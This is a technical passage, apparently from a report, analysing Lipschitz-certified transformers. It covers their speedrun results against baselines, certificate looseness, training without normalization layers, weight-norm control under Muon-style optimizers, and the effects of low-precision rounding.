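The certificate limits how much the scores can change when the embeddings shift. Replacing a word swaps one embedding for another. Both have RMS norms of at most 1, so they can differ by up to 2 if they point in opposite directions. If they are perpendicular and both have norm 1, they differ by about 1.4. With a bound of 10, a difference of 2 allows the scores to change by up to 20 in RMS norm.

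That limit is an average over the whole vocabulary. If nearly all of the change fell on one of the roughly 50,000 tokens, that token's score could move by 20 × √50,000, or about 4,500. A difference of 10 between two scores makes one token about 22,000 times as likely as the other, so changing a single word could completely reverse the prediction without violating the certificate.

For two embeddings at the maximum distance of 2, the Lipschitz bound adds nothing to the activation limit. If every norm is 1, the final token vectors have norms of at most 1, and a logit scale of 8 keeps the scores within an RMS norm of 8. Any two sets of scores then differ by at most 16, whatever the inputs. The Lipschitz bound of 8, multiplied by the distance of 2, also gives 16, so it is tighter only when the embeddings are closer together.

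The gap is far wider for the model with a cap of 16. If every norm is at the cap and the logit scale is the same, the activation limit of 10^20 means that any two sets of scores differ by at most about 3 × 10^22. The reported Lipschitz bound of 10^264 gives a tighter limit only when the input changes by less than 3 × 10^−242.

The bound of 10 guarantees that a small enough input shift cannot change the predicted token. The top token's lead shrinks fastest when its own score falls and the runner-up's rises by the same amount, so an input shift of size ε can reduce the lead by at most 10ε × √(2 × 50,000), or about 3,160ε. If the top token leads by 1, no shift smaller than 0.0003 in RMS norm can change the prediction. This holds even if every token in the sequence shifts by that much, since the max-token norm counts only the largest shift. The guarantee could be useful against rounding errors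 in the embeddings, but it is too weak to cover replacing a word.

### Dividing the scores

The bound depends partly on the choice of final logit scale. Newhouse and colleagues repeat a 2022 remark by Louis Béthune and colleagues that any classifier with a Lipschitz bound of L becomes 1-Lipschitz if all its scores are divided by L. As with the two image classifiers, the division does not change the model's accuracy or the input shifts it tolerates.

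In the model with every norm at 1, the Lipschitz bound of 8 comes entirely from the logit scale. Setting that scale to 1 after training would make the transformer 1-Lipschitz, but its accuracy would stay at 21% and it would be no more robust.

The division changes the probabilities. If one token's score is 8 higher than another's, it is about 3,000 times as likely. After dividing by 8, it is only 2.7 times as likely. A language model needs well-calibrated probabilities to reach a low loss and to sample text, so the division can make it worse, although it doesn't affect an image classifier that only has to pick a class.

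Dividing the scores of the model whose bound is 10^264 by that bound would make them almost equal. Every token would get a probability of about 1 in 50,000, for a loss of 10.8, and the ranking would be preserved only if the arithmetic were precise enough to distinguish such tiny scores. Newhouse and colleagues didn't divide their final scores by the bound, although they note that adjusting the scale during training could help. A model trained with a small logit scale can compensate by learning larger differences between its scores, but only as far as its weight caps allow.

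## The loss in quality at 145 million parameters

Newhouse and colleagues ran their largest experiments on the NanoGPT speedrun. Their best Lipschitz-bounded transformer trained on the same amount of text as the speedrun baseline had a perplexity a third higher. A bounded model matched the baseline only with a far larger bound and four times as much training text.

### The speedrun as a test

The speedrun grew out of Andrej Karpathy's replication of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. His code took 45 minutes on eight H100 GPUs to reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The contest, hosted in the *Modded-NanoGPT* repository, keeps the same hardware and target loss. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record fell to about 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year.

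The loss is an average over the first 10,485,760 tokens of the validation text. Results vary from run to run, so entrants must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that their mean loss is 3.28 or less. The rules in *modded nanogpt*, a copy of the repository, allow any change to the model or its training, apart from a few technical restrictions.

A new training method can look good only because nobody tuned the baseline, and the Shakespeare comparison may have had this problem. The speedrun baseline is much stronger because many people had competed to improve it. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce those improvements, takes 19 tasks from the contest's successive records.

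The same tuning makes the test hard for a certified model, because entrants had chosen their settings for a network with normalization layers and unconstrained weights. Newhouse and colleagues also removed several of the features that had made the record possible.

The main text of the paper refers to the record as of February 2025, while the appendix gives May 2025. Anyone repeating the test should be able to check which record the group started from in the training logs, which contain the full source code of each run.

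### The results

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Accuracy | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | 3.280 | 26.6 | 39.4% | None | 0.7 billion |
| Karpathy's baseline | 3.280 | 26.6 | Not reported | None | 8.9 billion |
| "Baseline (Modula)" | 3.491 | 32.8 | 37.4% | None | 0.7 billion |
| Cap of 1, spectral normalization | 5.047 | 156 | 21.2% | 10 | 0.7 billion |
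| Cap of 8, soft cap | 3.567 | 35.4 | 36.5% | 10^110 | 0.7 billion |
| Cap of 8, spectral normalization | 3.582 | 35.9 | 36.2% | 10^134 | 0.7 billion |
| Cap of 8, hard cap | 3.810 | 45.2 | 34.8% | 10^105 | 0.7 billion |
| Cap of 16, spectral normalization | 3.280 | 26.6 | 39.5% | 10^264 | 2.8 billion |
| *LipsFormer*, rebuilt for text | 4.130 | 62.2 | 30.1% | 10^130 | 0.7 billion |

Newhouse and colleagues give the variance of the final loss as 0.0008. That means a standard deviation of 0.028, so the difference of 0.015 between the soft cap and spectral normalization could easily be chance. If 0.0008 is actually the standard deviation, the difference is real but small. The hard cap's loss is 0.24 higher than the soft cap's, which is too large a difference to be chance in either case. The build-up of errors in the matrix sign could be responsible, but they did no run to test this.

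### Equal data and equal loss

After training on 0.7 billion tokens, the best capped model has a loss 0.287 nats higher than the speedrun baseline's (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Its perplexity is 33% higher and its accuracy is 2.9 percentage points lower. This comparison is the cleaner of the two because both models trained on the same amount of text.

The other comparison is of the tokens needed to reach about the same loss. The model with a cap of 16 reached 3.280 after 2.8 billion tokens, four times as many as the speedrun baseline needed but less than a third as many as Karpathy's. According to *Modded-NanoGPT*, an early version of the contest's code used 2.67 billion tokens to reach about 3.277, so the capped model learned about as much per token as that version did.

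However, the fourfold figure combines two changes. The group raised the cap from 8 to 16 and trained on 2.8 billion tokens instead of 0.7 billion. They report no run with only one of these changes, and no speedrun baseline trained on 2.8 billion tokens. Such a baseline would presumably have a loss below 3.28, so the capped model would still do worse.

Training on the extra text also takes longer. At the record's speed of 3 minutes for 0.7 billion tokens, 2.8 billion would take about 12 minutes, not counting the time for the weight corrections. The paper lists 5 to 10 minutes for its speedrun experiments, but that probably refers to the shorter runs.

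### No results between bounds of 10 and 10^105

The group reports large models with caps of only 1, 8 and 16. Between the first two, the perplexity falls from 156 to about 36 and the bound rises by more than 100 powers of ten. The procedure from the previous section gives a rough idea of what the caps in between would cost. These figures are for every norm at the cap, including the output matrix's, and a final logit scale of 8:

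| Cap | Approximate bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 340 |
| 2 | 2 × 10^8 |
| 4 | 10^51 |
| 8 | 2 × 10^139 |

A cap of 1.5 would give a bound in the hundreds, while a cap of 2 would give one in the hundreds of millions. If most of the improvement in perplexity happens by 1.5, a fairly good language model could have a modest bound, but if it takes a cap of 4, the certificate would be about as useless as it is at 8. A few short runs would show what cap is needed, which is probably the most useful thing to find out next.

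### An earlier Lipschitz transformer, rebuilt for text

The group also compared their models with *LipsFormer*, the vision transformer that had come closest to their aim. Its designers wanted stable training without warmup, the usual practice of starting with a very low learning rate and raising it gradually. They made four changes to a standard transformer:

- CenterNorm replaces layer norm. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which is the step that gives layer norm its unlimited magnification. It then multiplies by D/(D − 1), where D is the number of entries, so its Lipschitz constant is just above 1 for a long vector.
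- Attention compares queries and keys by the angle between them. It divides each query, key and value by its length, then multiplies the scores by a factor τ and the output by a factor ν. The scores stay between −τ and τ however long the original vectors were.
- The residual connection multiplies the block's output by a weight before adding it to the input, which limits how much each block can raise the bound.
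- Spectral initialization uses the spectral norm of each weight matrix to set its size at the start of training.

The changes worked well on images. *LipsFormer* reports that a small version of its model reached 81.6% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, after 100 passes through the training data without warmup. This was higher than the accuracy of Swin Transformer-Tiny, an established model, after 300 passes with warmup.

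Dividing a vector q by its length, like layer norm, can magnify small changes without limit when q is near zero. The published formula divides by √(‖q‖² + ε), where ε is a small positive number, so the magnification is at most 1/√ε. The official code sets ε to 0, which leaves attention with no finite bound, so the bound of 10^130 for the rebuilt model can hold only if ε is positive.

The exponent therefore depends partly on the choice of ε. Raising ε from 10^−6 to 10^−4 cuts the largest possible magnification from 1,000 to 100. If this term dominates the bound on each attention block, the change lowers the network's bound by a factor of up to 10^12 across 12 blocks. The model's output would hardly change, as long as its queries, keys and values are far from zero. The original analysis also makes a small error in listing GeLU among the functions with a Lipschitz constant of 1, when its constant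 is 1.1289.

The rebuilt model reached a loss of 4.130 on 0.7 billion tokens. The cap-8 model with spectral normalization has a similar bound, 10^134, and a loss 0.548 lower. This is only weak evidence for the 2025 design, because the group had moved an image model into a training setup that others had optimized for a different language model.

Unlike the other bound, the rebuilt model's bound was not known until the end of training. The group had to calculate it from the final weights because nothing limits the weight matrices after initialization. A longer run could have produced a far larger bound. *LipsFormer* suggests that constraining certain scaling parameters would extend the guarantee to the whole of training, but the MLP matrices would need limits too, since their norms enter the bound directly.

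### Too little freedom at a cap of 1

A likely reason for the high loss at a cap of 1 is that the network can barely use context. Attention is the only part of a transformer that brings in information from other tokens. With every norm at 1, the factor of 1/3 limits an attention block's output to an RMS norm of 1/3, and the residual average multiplies that by 1/24. Each attention block therefore adds at most 1/72 to the token vector. Later blocks can't magnify the addition, so removing the output of all 12 attention blocks would move the final vector by at most 12/72, or one sixth. (This calculation treats attention as a single head. Several heads can loosen the limit somewhat.)

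Attention also has to spread its weight almost evenly because its scores stay between −1 and 1, so the model has to predict the next token mostly from the current one. A high final logit scale can make the predictions more confident, but it magnifies every influence on them, including the current token's.

At a cap of 8, these limits mostly disappear. An attention block's output can be 64/3 (about 21) times as large as its input, so even after averaging, the block can add 0.89 times the input's norm. Scores can reach 64 for inputs of norm 1, which is more than enough to concentrate nearly all the attention on one token.

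The two models with spectral normalization fit this account. Both were trained on the same amount of text, and raising the cap from 1 to 8 lowered the loss from 5.047 to 3.582. The final logit scale may also have changed, since the group reports it only for the first model, but it seems unlikely to explain most of such a large improvement.

Furuya's approximation theorem is compatible with this loss in quality. It places no limit on the size of the Lipschitz transformer, so it doesn't guarantee that 145 million parameters arranged this way are enough. Predicting text well may also require a function with a Lipschitz constant above 10.

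### The remaining gap at a cap of 8

Much of the remaining 0.287 nats may come from the new architecture rather than the weight caps. If "Baseline (Modula)" is the architecture of Large and colleagues, switching to it accounts for 0.211 nats, nearly three quarters of the gap. Removing normalization and adding the soft cap would then account for the other 0.076.

This depends on which model the row refers to. The main text of the paper describes two baselines, the original speedrun and a version with the new attention and residual connections but no normalization. The second diverged, so it can't be the model with a loss of 3.491. The most likely candidate is a version that kept layer norm, as Large and colleagues did. That would also explain why the group lists its bound as infinite. Without layer norm, they could have calculated a finite bound from its final weights, as they did for *LipsFormer*.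 The training logs or Newhouse's thesis may identify the model in the row.

The loss in quality may also come from the features the group removed. Entrants had added the long skip connections, QK norm and squared ReLU because each helped them reach 3.28 sooner, so removing all of them at once should reduce quality. Normalization may matter most. In *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives*, Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-2 without normalization diverged until they reduced the sensitivity of its attention.

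The speedrun also used value embeddings, extra learned vectors that attention mixes into its values. The group doesn't list them among its changes. If they stayed in the model, they affect its quality, and the limit on the size of the values has to account for them.

The optimizer settings could also be wrong for the new network. The group kept the speedrun's other training methods, apart from some changes to Muon. One halves the update for a matrix with four times as many inputs as outputs, such as the second matrix of a typical MLP block. The residual averaging has a larger effect. If a Muon update changes a block's output by 0.1, an ordinary residual connection passes on all of it, while the averaged one passes on 0.004. Muon doesn't compensate, because its updates have a fixed size. A learning rate that suited the original network may therefore be too low for this one, which would fit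 with the capped model needing more text.

The group used the same cap for every weight matrix in a model, but some matrices may need a much higher cap than others. Raising the cap for only those matrices could also lower the loss for a given Lipschitz bound, particularly if they are in early blocks, where activations are still small.

The runs don't isolate the effect of each cause, but they suggest that the cap itself is the main problem when it is set to 1. The results at a cap of 16 show that a model with capped weights can reach a loss of 3.280 when trained on enough text. At a cap of 8, the lost features, the learning rate, the scales and the cap could each account for a substantial share of the gap.

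### Later tests of norm control

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the 145-million-parameter runs or a larger transformer with an enforced Lipschitz bound. But several 2026 projects have tested milder ways of controlling weight norms, and their results give some idea of how much quality a model loses from a norm constraint alone.

The closest comparison is in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026), where a six-layer language model was trained with Muon for 50,000 steps, with and without a cap on one of the matrices in the MLP block. There was no weight decay to help limit the weights. The final loss was 3.868 without the cap, and 3.876 and 3.874 with two versions of it. Different random seeds change the loss by about 0.05, so the cap caused no measurable drop in quality.

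In *Muown* (2026), freezing the length of every row of the weight matrices at its starting value gave better results than plain Muon at the smaller learning rates and kept training from diverging at a learning rate of 0.004. However, fixing the row lengths does not fix the spectral norm. A 256 × 256 matrix whose rows all have length 1 has a spectral norm of 1 if the rows are perpendicular and 16 if they are identical.

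The results in *MuonGS* (2026) suggest the opposite. This optimizer slows the growth of weight norms without stopping it. Each update is perpendicular to the current weights, with both treated as vectors, so their squared lengths add. Starting from length 1, 10,000 updates of length 0.01 would bring the weights to a length of only 1.41. In longer runs of models with 160 million and 400 million parameters, MuonGS gave lower perplexity than MuonH, which holds the norms fixed. The estimated advantage was equivalent to training on up to about 15% more tokens.

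An effect of 15% is small compared with the fourfold difference in the speedrun. But normalization changes what a norm constraint does. If a layer norm follows a matrix, doubling the matrix barely changes the network's output, so limiting the matrix's size barely restricts what the network can compute. The analysis in *MuonGS* assumes this kind of insensitivity to scale. In a certified transformer without normalization, the size of each matrix directly limits what the network can compute, so a cap could reduce quality much more.

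The following runs would help separate the explanations. Each should take minutes on eight H100s:

| Run | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Cap of 16 on 0.7 billion tokens | Effect of the higher cap without extra text |
| Speedrun baseline on 2.8 billion tokens | Gap at equal data in a longer run |
| Cap of 8 on 2.8 billion tokens | Whether the lower cap only slows learning |
| New attention and residual connections, with layer norm and no caps | Cost of the new architecture alone |
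| Cap of 8 with several learning rates | Cost of settings chosen for the original network |
| Caps of 1.5, 2 and 4 | Quality available at bounds between 10 and 10^105 |

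## Training without normalization layers, and in low precision

Newhouse and colleagues removed layer norm, QK norm and the logit softcap from their 145-million-parameter transformers. Every model with capped weights still trained, while the same architecture without caps diverged. The capped models also had much smaller activations than the speedrun baseline, which could make them easier to run in low precision, though they left most of that question to future work.

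### What the three stabilizers prevent

Layer norm stops growth in one block from compounding in the next. Suppose a network has 24 ordinary residual connections, and each block can double the length of its input. Each connection can then triple the length of a token vector, and all 24 together can multiply it by 3^24, or about 280 billion. If a layer norm resets the input of each block to length 1, each block adds at most 2, so a token vector that starts at length 1 ends at 49 or less.

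The weighted residual average, (23/24)x + (1/24)block(x), also helps limit how much vectors grow. While the weights stay small, the 24 blocks together can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most 2.7. If the weights grow until each block can multiply its input by 200, that factor rises to about 10^23.

QK norm keeps attention scores from growing too large. Two tokens with scores of 1 and 0 get 73% and 27% of the attention. With scores of 100 and 0, the second token's share is about 4 × 10^−44. Training can hardly correct this, because the gradient that reaches the scores is also close to zero.

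The logit softcap similarly limits the output scores. A softcap of 30 keeps every score between −30 and 30, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss on any prediction is at most about 71. Without a softcap, a single confident wrong prediction can have an arbitrarily large loss.

Some models also softcap their attention scores. Liu, Wang and Luo (2026) point out in *MUSEC* that this limits the scores only after the model has computed them, so the queries and keys can keep growing. They add that QK norm doesn't fit multi-head latent attention, which never constructs the full keys during inference.

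### The same model with and without caps

The new attention and the weighted residual connections weren't enough to keep training stable without a cap. The uncapped model had both, but its loss became NaN during training. All five capped runs used the same architecture and stayed stable, across three correction methods and caps of 1, 8 and 16.

Capping the weights probably kept these runs stable by breaking a feedback loop. Without normalization, larger weights produce larger activations and attention scores, which can make the next updates more damaging. A cap of 16 stops the weights from growing, even though the resulting Lipschitz bound is too large to be a useful guarantee. A small bound can't explain the stability, because the bounds ranged from 10 to 10^264, and the model with the largest bound trained for four times as long as the others.

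The group concludes that a model without the usual stabilizers needs weight constraints, but one diverging configuration is weak evidence for that, since a lower learning rate might also have prevented the divergence. They also don't report when the loss diverged or which matrices had grown by then, so the cause could be attention, the MLP blocks or the output scores.

Other models in the same experiments trained without a weight cap. If "Baseline (Modula)" kept layer norm, as seems likely, either normalization or a cap was enough to stabilize the new architecture. The rebuilt *LipsFormer* had neither ordinary layer norm nor a cap, but it rescaled its queries and keys, which has much the same effect as QK norm. The group also trained it with Muon and a weight decay of 0.1. If their code applies the decay in the usual way, the decay limits the weight norms to around 10. Gu and colleagues also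 got GPT-2 to train without normalization by making its attention less sensitive.

The speedrun experiments may also be too short to reveal some instabilities. The shorter ones last about 1,770 steps, and the one with 2.8 billion tokens lasts about 7,100 if it used the same batch size. In one case study in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, the loss of a small GPT-2 model began to creep up only after about 70,000 steps. Newhouse and colleagues leave open whether capped models would stay stable at larger scales.

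### How large the activations were

The group recorded the largest absolute value of any activation entry on one batch of about 393,000 tokens:

| Model | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | 148,480 |
| "Baseline (Modula)" | 1,464 |
| Cap of 8, soft cap | 292 |
| Cap of 16, spectral normalization | 160 |
| Cap of 8, spectral normalization | 103 |
| Cap of 8, hard cap | 71 |
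| Rebuilt *LipsFormer* | 61 |
| Cap of 1, spectral normalization | 14 |

The capped model that matches the speedrun's loss has a largest entry 928 times smaller than the speedrun's. The paper's discussion section gives a range of 50 to 110 for the capped models, but only two of the five fall in that range, so the range may come from an earlier set of runs.

The caps probably account for only part of the reduction. "Baseline (Modula)" has no weight constraint, and its largest entry is already about 100 times smaller than the speedrun's. The largest entry in the model with a cap of 16 is smaller by another factor of 9. The rebuilt *LipsFormer* has smaller activations than four of the five capped models.

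The activation function could explain much of the first drop. The speedrun model uses squared ReLU, which turns an entry of 385 into about 148,000. The rescaled GeLU in the capped models would turn the same entry into 341. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report where in the network the largest entries occurred. Recording the largest entry before and after each activation function would show whether it is right.

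In the model with a cap of 1, the weights keep the activations small. The group says that no activation in this model has an RMS norm above 1. If a vector of 768 entries (the width of the smallest GPT-2) has an RMS norm of 1, the squares of its entries sum to 768, so no entry can exceed √768, or about 27.7. The measured maximum of 14 is about half of that. For the other models, the figures describe only the tokens in that batch, and the next batch could contain a larger entry.

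### Other ways to stop norms growing under Muon

Large language models trained with plain Muon have had exploding attention scores, the kind of problem the 2025 group hoped to prevent. Moonshot AI developed MuonClip to prevent this in Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. MuonClip directly limits the query and key matrices but not the value, output or MLP matrices, so it can't guarantee a Lipschitz bound for the whole network.

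One explanation for the growth is that Muon ignores the size of the gradient. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* works this out for an idealized network in which normalization cancels any change in the scale of a weight matrix. Two things follow from that assumption:

- Rescaling the matrix doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component along the weights. Each step is then perpendicular to them, so the squared lengths add, as with MuonGS.
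- Doubling the weights halves the gradient. Ordinary gradient descent therefore takes smaller steps as the weights grow, while Muon's steps stay the same size because the matrix sign discards the gradient's scale.

After t steps, the length of the weights grows roughly in proportion to t^(1/4) under gradient descent and t^(1/2) under Muon. Training for 16 times as long therefore doubles the length under gradient descent and quadruples it under Muon. In a check on 24 weight matrices at one point in training, the gradients were almost exactly perpendicular to the weights on average, as the theory predicts. The theory doesn't apply to the certified transformers, because rescaling a matrix changes their loss.

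*Muown* traces the growth in spectral norm to the lengths of a matrix's rows. The square of the spectral norm equals the square of the longest row's length times a factor that measures how much the rows overlap. In a model with 500 million parameters, the spectral norm rose together with the length of the longest row, while the overlap factor rose briefly and then stayed bounded. Freezing the row lengths removed the steady growth. The resulting optimizer, also called Muown, trains the row lengths as separate parameters and uses Muon to update only the directions of the rows. Models trained with Muown had lower perplexity than those trained with Muon at sizes from 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

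### Clipping the update instead of the weights

A weight cap directly limits the norm of a weight matrix. With update clipping alone, the norm can keep rising for as long as training continues, because clipping limits only how far each step can move the matrix.

Musec, the optimizer that Liu and colleagues propose, computes each update by capping the singular values of the momentum (the running average of gradients) at a threshold D. Muon's matrix sign enlarges directions that barely appeared in the momentum, whereas Musec leaves them unchanged. If D is 0.05 and the momentum has singular values of 1, 0.05 and 0.001, Muon turns them all into 1, while Musec turns them into 0.05, 0.05 and 0.001. In practice, Liu and colleagues use a smooth approximation that replaces each singular value w with Dw/√(w² + D²).

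SPECTRA, a similar method that others developed at the same time, clips the update but carries the unclipped momentum forward. Suppose the momentum has a singular value of 10 in some direction, the gradients there drop to zero, and the momentum decays to 95% of its value at each step. With D = 0.05, SPECTRA takes full-sized steps in that direction for about 100 more steps. Musec stores the clipped value of 0.05, so its steps start shrinking immediately.

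Liu and colleagues compared these methods on models with 491 million to 1.63 billion parameters, at learning rates from 0.01 to 0.8. At low learning rates, the methods reached about the same loss on the smallest model. At the highest rate for each model, Muon failed to converge at every size. MuonClip failed on the two smaller models and had a much higher loss on the largest. Musec and SPECTRA remained stable.

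In the middle-sized model at a learning rate of 0.2, spectral norms reached 300 to 400 under Muon. MuonClip slowed the growth of the query and key matrices' norms, but those of the other matrices still became large. With Musec and SPECTRA, all the norms stayed below 10.

Part of this gap comes from step size. The clipping threshold in that run was 0.05, so a Musec update had a norm of at most 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, compared with about 0.2 for Muon. Over the run's 4,740 steps, the updates could add up to a norm of at most 47 for Musec and 948 for Muon, ignoring changes in the learning rate and any rescaling for the shape of the matrix. A comparison with Muon at a learning rate of 0.01 would be fairer, since the two optimizers' steps would be closer in size.

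The norms under Muon are also hard to reconcile with the usual formula for weight decay. The selected decay strengths were 1.2 for the attention matrices and 0.3 for the MLP matrices, which would limit the norms to about 0.8 and 3.3 with Muon's usual weight decay. The code must scale the decay or the updates differently, so these runs provide little evidence about how well ordinary weight decay controls norms under Muon.

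The cap in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* also acts on updates. In the simplest version, it removes the part of each update that would raise the matrix's largest singular value. Without weight decay, the norms of the capped MLP matrices were between 85 and 145 after 50,000 steps, compared with 99 to 219 in the uncapped model. As with Zhao's Muon++, the other singular values can still grow, so the cap slows the norm's growth but doesn't stop it.

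A second version caps the variance of a layer's output instead of the norm of its weights. This matters when some input directions are much stronger than others. In one layer, a single direction accounted for 74% of the output's variance without a cap, 60% with a cap on the weights and 30% with a cap on the output.

The cap made more difference in a mixture-of-experts model, where a small "router" matrix selects four of 64 MLPs, or "experts", for each token. Without a cap, one expert in the first layer was chosen for 99.9% of tokens. Capping the scores used to select experts reduced this to 22%. The final loss also fell, from 3.735 to 3.692, but with only one seed, that difference could be due to chance.

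| Method | What it limits | Fixed limit on every weight norm? | Normalization layers | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft cap, hard cap or spectral normalization | Every weight matrix | Yes, apart from numerical errors | Removed | 145 million parameters |
| MuonClip | Query and key matrices | No | Kept in the tests by Liu and colleagues | 1 trillion (Kimi K2) |
| SPECTRA | Update | No | Kept in the tests by Liu and colleagues | 1.63 billion in those tests |
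| Musec | Momentum and update | No | Kept | 1.63 billion |
| Muown | Growth of row lengths, which it trains separately | No | Unchanged from the original model | 2.7 billion |
| Removing the part of an update that raises the largest singular value or variance | Update | No | Kept | Size of the smallest GPT-2 |

The later tests support the idea that unchecked norm growth under Muon can destabilize training, and that limiting it allows higher learning rates. None of them removes normalization to see whether norm control can replace it.

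### A crash caused by rounding

The small GPT-2 model mentioned above failed because its attention scores became too large for bfloat16. This format stores only seven bits of a number's fraction, so the gap between neighboring numbers widens as they get larger. The gap is about 0.004 between 0.5 and 1, but 64 between 8,192 and 16,384, where rounding can shift a score by up to 32. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so shifting one score by 32 changes the ratio of its attention weight to another by a factor of e^32, or about 80 trillion.

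According to *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, the failure starts when the query and key matrices grow along the strongest directions of their input. The attention scores then grow too, and many come close to the highest score in their row. FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention, processes each row in pieces and subtracts the highest score so far, which loses precision in bfloat16. Errors accumulate in the attention output, and the loss begins to rise.

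In the uncapped run, the loss was 3.33 at step 70,000, 3.76 at step 100,000 and 5.19 at step 120,000. The capped run limited each attention head's queries and keys separately, which took about 5% more computation. It survived a similar surge around step 86,000, but this kind of cap is loose enough that the highest score in one head still reached 27,264. Holding every weight norm to 1 and dividing by d keeps attention scores between −1 and 1 (treating attention as a single head), so rounding a score to bfloat16 shifts it by at most 0.002.

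### Comparing the activations with number formats

A number format divides its bits between an exponent, which sets the range, and a fraction, which sets the precision. The two common 8-bit formats, E4M3 and E5M2, are named for their numbers of exponent and fraction bits (M stands for mantissa, another word for the fraction).

| Format | Largest value | Largest relative rounding error in the normal range |
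|---|---|---|
| float32 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.000006% |
| bfloat16 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.4% |
| fp16 | 65,504 | 0.05% |
| fp8, E5M2 | 57,344 | 12.5% |
| fp8, E4M3 | 448 | 6.25% |

The speedrun baseline's largest activation, 148,480, is too large for fp16 and both fp8 formats. It was probably stored in bfloat16, because it is a multiple of 1,024, the gap between bfloat16 numbers of that size. The largest activation in each of the five capped models is below 448 and would fit in any of these formats. The largest in "Baseline (Modula)" is 1,464, which would fit in all but E4M3.

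A model can still use fp8 when its activations are too large, because software can first divide a whole array of numbers by a common factor. But this also shrinks the small entries, and E4M3 rounds anything below about 0.001 in magnitude to zero. Bringing 148,480 down to 448 requires dividing by 331, so every original entry below about 0.32 in magnitude becomes zero. If the other entries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, that is a quarter of them. When the largest entry is 160, the software can instead multiply by 2.8, and only entries below 0.00035 become zero.

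Even when activations are small, low precision can erase weight updates. A 768 × 768 matrix with all its singular values at 1 has entries of typical size 0.036. When the learning rate is 0.001, a Muon update changes such an entry by about 0.00004. The gap between bfloat16 numbers near 0.036 is 0.00024, so ordinary rounding would discard the change. Training therefore needs a more precise copy of the weights, or some other way of accumulating small updates. Weight caps help a little, because the gaps between bfloat16 numbers widen as the numbers get larger.

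### What the group ran in low precision

Newhouse and colleagues used several levels of precision:

| Experiment or operation | Precision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications in the linear layers of the large transformers | fp8 | The capped models trained |
| Weight corrections in the large transformers | bfloat16 | Slightly better results |
| Main runs of the small image classifiers, including corrections | float32 | The results reported for CIFAR-10 |
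| Additional runs of the small image classifiers | bfloat16 | About as good as float32 |

The fp8 runs show that capped transformers can train with their main multiplications in eight bits, but the group reports no comparison between fp8 and a more precise format on the same model, so it's unclear whether the caps made this possible. The group also doesn't name the fp8 format or describe how the software scaled the numbers.

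Newhouse and colleagues left to future work the question of whether small activations make low-precision training and inference easier. A useful test would be to train a capped and an uncapped model to the same loss, convert both to fp8 or lower precision, and compare how much the performance of each drops. The uncapped model should use GeLU rather than squared ReLU, since the activation function may explain much of the difference in activation range.

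### Why the hard cap fails on large matrices

The hard cap built from two matrix signs can be inaccurate in low precision because it subtracts one large number from another to get a small one. For a singular value σ above the cap β, it computes ½[β + σ − (σ − β)]. With σ = 100 and β = 1, this is ½(101 − 99) = 1.

The subtraction works only if the 99 is accurate. If the second matrix sign returns 0.95 instead of 1, the 99 becomes 94.05 and the result is about 3.5, far above the cap. Errors from the first matrix sign and rounding add to the problem, because bfloat16 numbers near 100 are 0.5 apart. With σ = 1.01, a 5% error in the second sign would change the result by only 0.00025, so the method is safe when every singular value starts close to the cap.

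This fits the earlier test on random matrices, where the method began to fail at a norm of 100. More rounds of the polynomial make the matrix sign more accurate, but the number needed may grow exponentially with the norm.

The version that computes one larger matrix sign avoids the problem because its errors mostly cancel. With a cap of 1, it effectively calculates the signs of σ + 1 and σ − 1, then adds half their sum to σ times half their difference. At σ = 100, if the approximation returns 0.95 for the signs of both 101 and 99, the difference is 0 and the result is 0.95, just under the cap. The extra computation is most worthwhile for clipping gradients, whose norms can spike at any time.

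### Why the certificate does not cover rounding

A Lipschitz certificate assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds its numbers and so computes a slightly different function. Rounding has no Lipschitz bound. In E4M3, the representable numbers just above 128 are 16 apart, so 135.9 rounds to 128 and 136.1 rounds to 144. The inputs differ by 0.2 and the outputs by 16, which is 80 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach 136 from opposite sides.

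A guarantee for the computed network therefore needs an extra term. If rounding moves the output by at most E for any input, and the exact network has a bound of K, two computed outputs can differ by at most

K‖x − y‖ + 2E

For example, suppose the 24-connection network has every norm at 1 and a final logit scale of 8, and rounding changes each block's output by at most 0.1 in RMS norm but has no other effect. The residual average divides each error by 24, so the 24 errors add up to at most 0.1 in the final vector and 0.8 in the scores. The scores for x and y can each be off by this much, so the guarantee becomes 8‖x − y‖ + 1.6.

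With a bound of 10 and a lead of 1, the exact certificate protects a prediction against input shifts of up to about 0.0003, which move the scores by at most 0.003 in RMS norm. The extra 1.6 from rounding is about 500 times larger, so the guarantee is lost even for these small shifts. Actual rounding errors tend to cancel and would usually be much smaller, but a proof must cover the worst case. Running the trained model in float32 would make the rounding term far smaller.

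Rounding also changes the weights. A 768 × 768 matrix with every singular value at 1 has entries whose squares add up to 768. If rounding to E4M3 changed every entry by the maximum 6.25% in the worst pattern, the spectral norm could rise from 1 to as much as 2.7. With random rounding errors, the matrix of errors would have a norm of only about 0.05. A certificate should therefore use the norms of the rounded matrices that the model multiplies by.

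Analyzing the rounding this way would be pointless for the model with a bound of 10^264. The proof has to allow for later layers amplifying an early error by almost that factor, which would make even float32 rounding errors enormous.

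## How loose the bounds are

A bound of 10^264 could mean that a model is extremely sensitive to its input, or that the calculation greatly overstates its sensitivity. The looseness of a certificate is the certificate divided by the true Lipschitz constant. The two-layer ReLU network in the introduction had a certificate of 9 and a true constant of 5, so the looseness was 1.8. Rescaling the output changes both numbers by the same factor, so it doesn't change the looseness.

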